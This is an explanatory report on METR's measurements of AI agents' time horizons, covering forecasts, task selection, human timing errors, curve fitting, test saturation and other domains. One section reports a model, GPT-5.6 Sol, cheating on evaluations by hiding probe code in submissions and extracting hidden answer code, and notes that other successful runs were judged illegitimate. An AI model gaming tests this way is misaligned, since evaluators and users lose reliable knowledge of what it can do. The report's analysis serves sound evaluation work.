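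Models also use more computing power on each task than they used to. Ord has argued that this was the main driver of recent progress. *METR Time Horizons* points out that his account, too, implies a return to the slower pace before long, since a company cannot keep raising the cost of every task at the same rate. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has published a reply to Ord.

New data from OpenAI suggest that pretraining may now be contributing as well. The company measured how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of the company's code before any reinforcement learning. The score, log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts the text better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per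 year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) emphasizes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the faster decline.

However, two broader measures of ability, the Epoch index and METR's own MCI, show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note of 5 December, METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers. A model might be much better at predicting text and still gain little on tests that reward long reasoning. If this explanation is right, better pretraining would not necessarily lengthen time horizons in proportion.

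Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for the speed-up that began in 2024. The evidence is more divided on what explains the pace of growth in 2026. The forecast that growth will soon slow depends on reinforcement learning still being the main cause.

### How good have forecasts from the trend been?

Forecasts that extended the original trend, a doubling every seven months, were soon far too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, that trend gives a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes in April 2026. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, nearly five times as long. Kwa and colleagues had noted in their first paper that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but they had data from only six models.

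Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more careful forecast on 14 January 2026. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, after METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, given its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the results on individual tasks were hard to dismiss. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon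 would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could build tasks long enough to measure it.

Cotra's mistake was mostly her choice of trend. If time horizons double every four months, a five-hour horizon reaches 40 hours in a year, her 80th-percentile forecast. She made only a small adjustment for the faster pace, so she treated an outcome in line with recent models as a tail case. Her revised figure fits the later evidence better. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November, a 12-hour horizon in February grows to almost 100 hours by the end of December.

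Forecasts have also been too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared two projections with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in their internal research work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

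Most of that gap is between tests and real work, so it does not show that anyone extrapolated METR's trend badly. But the ratios also imply that *AI 2027* was about three times too high even against the estimates from Epoch's index, a proxy for performance on METR's kind of task. The original scenario assumed growth would keep accelerating.

*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, which has not yet been confirmed or ruled out. METR's November figure shows no slowdown, but one would take some time to appear in a line fitted through several generations of models.

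## How much does the trend depend on the choice of tasks?

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon depends on which tasks it includes, how long it estimates each one takes a person, and which curve it fits to the agent's passes and fails. For a forecast, it matters more whether these choices affect the slope of the trend.

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. Of the tasks, 66 are short ones that take people seconds, and 157 come from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. The other five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

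No task in the METR (2026) suite takes more than 30 hours. When METR released the suite, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other 26, more than four-fifths of these long tasks, had only estimated times, compared with about a fifth of the shorter tasks.

The change of suite also served as a test of how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks. It removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

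| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

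Most of the new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, but they fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart, the doubling time is 6.2 months using the old figures and 4.9 months using the new ones. For all models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, but it traced only a small part of the difference to that. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

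January's change of task suite moved the doubling time by 34 days, which is a reason for caution about METR's latest figure. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is only 21 days shorter than the January figure. According to Newsroom America, the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and these alone could account for the difference.

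For the most capable models, a handful of tasks can move the horizon by hours. In March, Alexander Barry of METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without METR's 34 public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve improving a program's performance. Barry therefore suspects that the scores are genuine and that the horizon fell so far because it depends heavily on a few tasks.

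METR's confidence intervals account for chance in which of its tasks ended up in the suite. To calculate them, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of its task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and measures how much the results vary when it refits the curve each time. The intervals don't show how the results would change with kinds of tasks that METR never wrote. METR acknowledges that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection.

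Results from a different set of tasks are a better check on that. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that horizons on an unrelated machine-learning benchmark doubled roughly every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. The post compares this with METR's long-run figure of seven months, but METR's post-2023 figure of 4.3 months is closer and covers nearly the same period. Language models estimated how long the WeirdML tasks would take people, so the agreement is better evidence about the choice of tasks than about how long they take people.

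### How long the tasks take people

Estimates of human time can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

Barry measured the errors in task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and estimates with the times people later recorded. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most of the long tasks have no recorded times to average.

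The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, so random errors don't fully cancel out at the top of the range. If ten tasks each take eight hours but METR records one of them as taking 20, an agent that solves that one gets credit for 20 hours' work. One of two corrections Barry tried was to count every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

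The other correction, SIMEX, adds extra random error to the human times, measures how much the horizons rise, and extrapolates backwards to times with no error. It lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry considers this estimate very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

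METR's practice of dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, because only people fast enough to finish contribute a time. The HCAST contributor gives the example of one task that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes one to 100 hours. If METR has successful timings for both, it would record about the same length for each.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), estimated how these uncertainties affect the horizons and doubling times. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The second result quantifies the objection, made in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, that METR treats human times as known exactly.

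A systematic error had a larger effect. If METR's timings were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Transformer criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people, and an unusually slow or fast group could shift the horizons by roughly this much. METR's conventions also matter, though less. METR says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise its estimates of task length by about 25% on average. It also says that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than the people it hired.

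The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of 131 days. If every horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date of a one-month horizon would shift by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the seven-month rate and four at the latest rate.

### When timing errors change the slope

The slope depends only on the ratios between horizons. The table uses two invented models, released two years apart, to show what happens to the growth rate if METR's human times are wrong in different ways.

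| Assumption | First model | Second model | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded times are right | 15 minutes | 16 hours | 64 times | 4 months |
| Every task really takes half as long | 7.5 minutes | 8 hours | 64 times | 4 months |
| Short tasks are right, but 16-hour tasks really take 4 hours | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 16 times | 6 months |

On a logarithmic chart, the constant error lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The error that grows with task length makes the line too steep, because it overstates the later model's time horizon but not the earlier one's.

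METR came across an error of the second kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when it repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from real software projects, and found a doubling time of under three months. The human times for that benchmark leave out the time a programmer needs to get to know the code. If that takes an hour, a fix listed at five minutes really takes 65 minutes, and one listed at eight hours takes nine. The listed times differ by a factor of 96 but the real ones by a factor of about eight, so a model that moves from the short fix to the long one appears to have improved far more than it has.

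Over the full history of the trend, even an error in task times that grows with task length has a limited effect on the doubling time. METR points out that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. Suppose its times are right for the shortest tasks, but the error grows steadily until the times for the longest tasks are four times too high. The true range is then a factor of 2,500, so there were 11.3 doublings instead of the recorded 13.3, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 8.2 months.

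The same error matters much more over a single year. On the current suite, the horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 3.3 months. If the tasks that put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours really take a little over three hours, the horizon doubled every seven months and there was no acceleration. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has warned that misjudging the length of the long tasks, most of which have no human timings, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

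Barry's corrections are too small to remove the acceleration. With the SIMEX figure for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 4.1 months that year. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, which still gives a doubling every five months. So growth probably sped up, though perhaps by less than the chart shows.

Growth may have been faster than METR measured if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Its times for those tasks would then be too short compared with its times for easy ones, and it would underestimate the later models' time horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

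### Which curve to fit

METR's logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very easy task. Agents sometimes do, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. Because the suite has few long tasks to constrain the curve at long task lengths, the shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

Better results on short tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. When Barry changed the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and left the rest alone, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR corrected a similar distortion in March. Its statistical procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made recent models' curves too shallow and raised their 50% horizons.

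Barry also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length, including the Weibull curve and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To see which predicted best, he hid one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that METR's data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model.

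The next table collects some of Barry's results for Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the limit of the suite.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| SIMEX correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
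| SIMEX correction, public tasks left out | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these lie within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But because these changes all lower the estimate, the true figure is more likely to be below 12 hours than the published interval implies.

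### Is a tenfold rise always the same advance?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's results for 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They required only that longer tasks not be easier on average. Barry had earlier fitted a separate spline for each model, but these did not predict better. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all the models together, so each part of it is based on much more data.

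The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is on average not much harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes.

They then tested the new curve on tasks that had not been used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, varying how they measured error and how much weight large families received. The new curve did better on all 12 than the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's standard curve on 11. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For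 the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Suppose that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans normally adds ten points of difficulty, but that going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only two. An AI whose ability grows by one point a month would take less than two months to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and then ten months to reach 5 hours. The growth of its horizon would slow sharply even though its ability grew steadily.

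The difference also shows in success rates. Nguyen and Fithian compared a model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon and found that their success rates were unusually close at every task length. A user would notice little improvement from the second model, even though its horizon is nearly four times as long.

METR's chart still shows real, steady growth in ability on these tasks. Besides horizons, the new method gives each model an ability score based on its results across the whole suite. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two were almost identical. METR's method assumes a straight line, which smooths over the flat stretch, so its published horizons behave more like ability scores than literal human times. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential, but they question whether some of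 the points were labelled with the right times, such as "four minutes" or "15 minutes".

Ability scores have no natural unit either. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so no chart can establish on its own that one advance was twice as large as another. This objection applies fully to a claim that AI in general is improving exponentially. It is less serious for the comparison between 3 to 30 minutes and 30 minutes to 5 hours, because that comparison refers to success rates on actual tasks.

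### Which claims survive

The long-run slope is the most secure result within the tested range. Errors in human completion times barely change it, and a different benchmark gives a similar pace. The change of task suite moved the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, so four months and five months are both plausible. The claim that growth sped up is less secure because it relies more on a few long tasks, most of which METR did not time.

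The level is much less certain. An estimate that the best model of February 2026 had a 12-hour horizon could be wrong by a factor of two for any of several reasons. METR itself sees little point in caring whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If a policy took effect when a model's horizon passed a particular number of hours, whether a model triggered it would therefore depend partly on METR's choices about timing and curve fitting.

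The evidence is weakest for comparisons at longer task lengths. A one-month horizon is about two and a half doublings beyond the longest task in the January suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why human time and difficulty should have the same relation for longer tasks, and they describe a possible future in which the curve flattens again beyond one day.

Cotra notes that one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a month-long software project usually divides into parts that different people can build. If agents could plan and divide up such projects well, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but she thinks it could work surprisingly well.

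If the curve does flatten there, a small gain in ability could lengthen horizons from two weeks to a year. Anyone watching for a jump in ability itself would get a false alarm, although agents that could suddenly run year-long projects would still matter a great deal. If the curve steepens instead, perhaps because long projects require judgment that short ones do not, ability could accelerate while the horizon kept doubling at its usual pace.

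## What happens when models outgrow the tests or cheat on them?

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and by spring 2026 the best models were close to saturating the suite. Cheating also made one model's time horizon hard to measure in June, when METR's estimate was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model broke the rules.

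### Why estimates spread out near the limit

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it passes to locate the agent's horizon. If the agent passes them all, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but not how long.

METR's curve shows how quickly the tests become less informative as agents' horizons grow. Suppose the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more each took people exactly 12 hours, and the slope b is 0.8, as in the earlier worked example. The table shows how many of these tasks agents with different horizons should solve on average.

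| 50% horizon | Expected successes out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 17.3 |
| 32 hours | 21.3 |
| 64 hours | 24.6 |
| 128 hours | 26.9 |
| 256 hours | 28.5 |

The first doubling of the horizon adds four successes, but the last adds fewer than two. Chance moves the count by about two or three tasks in either direction, so an agent with a 128-hour horizon could easily get the same score as one with a 256-hour horizon.

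The lower end of a confidence interval is more reliable than the upper end. An agent that solves most of the eight-hour tasks clearly has a horizon of several hours, however it would perform on tasks that nobody has written. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's data file has a central estimate of about 17.4 hours, but METR announced the result as "at least 16 hours". On 8 May 2026, the day it added the model to its chart, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

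The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because the suite has plenty of tasks of that length. Metavert's table, taken from METR's data file, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7. The top of that interval is about four times the bottom, compared with six and a half times for the 50% horizon. An analyst could therefore follow the 80% trend for a while after the 50% horizon becomes too long to measure. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would also reach 16 hours around the end of 2026.

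### Assessing models without a horizon

An upper bound on an agent's ability lets an evaluator rule out some capabilities. If an agent fails nearly every 40-hour task, it is unlikely to run a month-long research project alone. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find such a bound for Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before.

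METR could not establish the bound, and said that testing alone would provide one only if METR developed more hard tasks. It did observe that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions, and that on a more open-ended research task the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

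By September, information from the developer had become the main evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member who tracks the company's AI research capabilities. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for the same length of time and tested it on five tasks.

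METR's tests of all these September models included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. This kind of test saturates less easily than a pass-or-fail task because there is usually a way to make training even faster. But a faster training run does not convert into a number of human hours. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the speedrun, Anthropic's questionnaire answers and a researcher interview. That judgment gives the direction of the change but not a size that could be plotted on the horizon chart.

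Metavert found on 6 October that the chart's page had logged no updates since 8 May. At the 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold over that period.

METR also used the long-run trend to help interpret the new models. It listed background information about trends among its evidence for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and described Mythos 5's results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Past growth is a sensible guide to what an ordinary new model can do, but a poor guide to the extraordinary model that an early warning has to catch. If the tests are too easy to show a large departure from the trend, results consistent with the trend are also consistent with a model well above it. Anthropic's 212 benchmark scores reduce this danger because some of those benchmarks were probably hard enough to show further improvement, but METR then depends on Anthropic for the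 evidence that would reveal an unexpectedly capable model.

That dependence extends to publication. METR drafted its summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 under unpaid agreements, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

### How cheating changes the estimate

Evaluators can add harder tasks when a model passes too many, but cheating makes a model's results on the existing tasks hard to interpret. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

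METR's usual rule is to mark such runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol it also tried two alternatives.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or some 16 months of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

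The estimate moves so far because the suite provides little information about long tasks. In the example of 31 twelve-hour tasks, an agent that solves 17 without cheating has a horizon of about 16 hours. If it cheats on ten of the others and the evaluator counts those as solved, the total rises to 27 and the horizon to about 128 hours.

Each scoring rule also makes a different assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, so this rule can set the horizon too low. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving the run out pushes the estimate up if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the rule then removes the model's hardest tasks from its record. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule also left METR with no data on several informative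 long tasks.

METR's standard rule is the best of these for judging what work a user could hand over to an agent, since few users want a program that only appears to pass its tests. It can be too strict for judging danger, because breaking into hidden files takes skill, and an agent that is good at it might also be good at cyberattacks. An official worried about that would want METR to report the cheating separately.

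Undetected cheating inflates a model's measured horizon, the opposite of what strict scoring does. Metavert reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 re-examined successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In the example above, removing 16% of the successes of an agent with an apparent 32-hour horizon would reduce that horizon to about 18 hours. If newer models cheat more and reviewers miss it at the same rate, the measured trend will be steeper than the real one. If reviewers catch nearly all of it, the trend may be too flat, because some of the runs they mark as failures come from models that could have done the task without cheating.

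METR nevertheless believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not fully automate AI research. It based this view on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and, again, on the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the strict estimate of 11.3 hours was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Mythos's. That fits METR's view, though the estimate is one of the numbers METR declined to rely on.

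More careful task design would help. METR thinks the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. Closing a loophole or stating a rule more clearly may therefore recover some usable runs. But this sensitivity to wording also means two evaluators with slightly different instructions could measure quite different horizons for the same model.

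### Longer tasks and what they cost

METR's November 2026 update includes longer, more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment about research, Newsroom America reports. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding needed much more work. Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the update's title.

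There is good evidence that longer tasks can restore precision. On METR's original suite, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 11 times the bottom. On the January 2026 suite, which has more long tasks, the interval is 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the top is only about four times the bottom.

The improvement ended in February, the month after METR introduced the suite, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The interval for that model ran from 5.3 to about 61 hours, again a more than elevenfold range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would need only about a year to catch up with a suite whose longest task was ten times as long.

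Making tests long enough to measure new models is expensive because people have to do the tasks too. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks of one month each, or 167 working hours, and had four people attempt each one, as it typically does. That would take about 20,000 hours, eight times the human work behind its first paper. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the work would cost $2 million. It would also take at least a month, during which horizons would grow by about a fifth. If METR kept the number of tasks constant and lengthened them as fast as the models' horizons grew, the hours of human work would rise tenfold every year.

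It is cheaper to ask experts how long a task would take, as METR did for most of the long tasks in the January suite. These estimates may be especially unreliable for month-long projects, because few experts will have done exactly the same project. Everyone who builds a benchmark could also help spread the cost by recording how long people took on it, so that analysts could pool the results.

New tasks also change what the chart measures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the January suite slightly changed the quantity METR was estimating, but said the improvement was worth it. To connect two suites, METR can run the same models on both, as it did with 14 models in January. The connection weakens as the new tasks get longer, because old models fail nearly all the new tasks and the newest models pass nearly all the old ones. Only the models in between give useful results on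 both suites.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots whenever a suite adds longer tasks. The plots would show whether the relationship between human time and difficulty flattens again for tasks that take people more than a day. Timing the tasks more accurately would not fix that problem.

### Do horizons of several weeks mean anything?

Better tasks can make an estimate more precise, but some long tasks may be long only because one person is doing them. METR requires a task to be one connected piece of work, which already excludes a thousand separate maths problems. Cotra compares many large software projects to a school test with 100 questions, which is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each.

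According to Cotra, the parts of a task gradually depend less on each other as tasks get longer. In a simple browser game that one person writes in a day, the rules depend on how the graphics work, and handling the player's input means changing the main program again, so it is fastest for one person to make all these small decisions. Over a month, a written design and a list of separate jobs start to become worth the effort, and projects that take years of labour nearly always have to be split up.

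AI agents could use the same method. A manager agent would spend its working week dividing up the project, other agents would each build a part, and all of them would keep records so that none had to remember the whole project. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed records than a human team would tolerate. Cotra's main doubt is that people on such projects also benefit from an intuitive sense of the larger plan, which written tickets do not fully capture.

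Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team would need. The effect of this change follows from Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing. If one person needs T hours, a share s of the work must happen in sequence, and the rest divides perfectly among n people, the team needs

T × (s + (1 − s)/n)

hours. Take a 1,000-hour project in which a tenth of the work is sequential. A team of 20 would finish it in 145 hours. A 100-hour debugging problem that nobody can divide still takes 100 hours, however many people join in. By METR's measure the project is ten times as long as the debugging problem, but by team time it is only about one and a half times as long.

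If team time is the better guide to difficulty, an agent system that could handle the debugging problem might need only a modest improvement to complete the project. Its horizon in ordinary human time would then rise sharply without a comparable rise in ability. But team time would be even harder to measure, because a single attempt by that team of 20 would use 2,900 hours of labour, more than all the timed attempts in METR's first paper combined.

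How precisely a task is specified can matter as much as its length. In early 2026, agents built a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Such projects would take people weeks or months, and the results were imperfect but better than most people expected. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, when METR measured about 12 hours for the best model. A test suite could therefore produce either estimate, depending on how many of its long tasks were fully specified.

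A long horizon can still be useful. A government worried about what AI could build cares whether a system of agents can finish a six-month project, largely regardless of whether it takes one agent or fifty. METR could test that by giving the whole system the project and a fixed budget. Some work is also hard to divide, such as a mathematician's year on a single conjecture. But a horizon based on divisible projects measures how well agents organise work, while one based on the mathematician's year measures how long an agent can keep a single line of thought on course. There is no reason to expect these two abilities to grow at the same rate, so a figure for a one-month horizon would need a description of the tasks behind it.

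Money may be a better scale than hours for projects of this size. Cunningham's July 2026 survey in METR's *Notes* covers measures that compare agents with people and track how an agent's performance changes with spending. An evaluator could use such a measure to report what a project costs a team of agents and what it would cost a human team. These figures would remain meaningful however many agents shared the work.

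## Does the trend hold outside software?

METR first looked beyond its own tasks in July 2025, when *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* drew on nine existing benchmarks. The researchers found or estimated how long the questions take people, then converted published scores into time horizons. The table shows horizons as of 2025, and today's models are well past them.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
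|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | measured as time between failures | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

Horizons on METR's own software tasks were in the middle of the first group, so neither their length nor their growth was unusual. Horizons for computer use were far shorter but grew about as fast. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

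If the task horizon in another domain is shorter than in software but grows at the same rate, that domain trails software by a fixed time. For example, a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the shorter one reaches any given length about 23 months after the software horizon does, so the software trend gives almost two years' warning for that domain.

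The warning time depends on growth rates staying equal across domains. Suppose the software horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, while the computer-use horizon starts 50 times shorter and doubles every eight. Software then reaches a one-month horizon in two and a half years, and computer use reaches it more than six years later. A lag can also close suddenly if a single fixable weakness causes it. The paper introducing one computer-use benchmark attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, although METR doubted that this could explain the poor results on a second benchmark.

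The computer-use figures also rest on the assumption that AI success falls as tasks take people longer, at the same rate as in METR's own suite. METR had only overall scores for those benchmarks, so it could not check this. If success falls more slowly, the same rise in scores represents more doublings, and the real doubling time is shorter.

The data for every domain except self-driving came from benchmarks, which are easy to run and score and therefore easy to train on. METR could not tell how far performance on real tasks lags behind benchmark performance, or whether the two improve at the same rate.

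### When human time does not predict success

By Nguyen and Fithian's definition, an agent has a horizon only if its success rate keeps falling as tasks take humans longer. If it does equally well on short and long tasks, no particular task length marks the limit of what it can do.

Video understanding failed in roughly this way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, or about 17 hours. Yet OpenAI's o3, a later and stronger model, had a software horizon of only 110 minutes.

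A video's length is a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer a question about it, since they can skip through it. METR therefore ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. It still found no clear relationship between the length of the relevant part and the model's success. METR suspects that questions about long videos take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones. It had no data on how long people take to answer the questions, though that might predict success better.

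METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models. The relationship between task length and failure can also disappear as models improve. On a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo but was only weakly related to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A domain can therefore have a usable horizon for years and lose it once the best models rarely fail.

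### Horizons across the labour market

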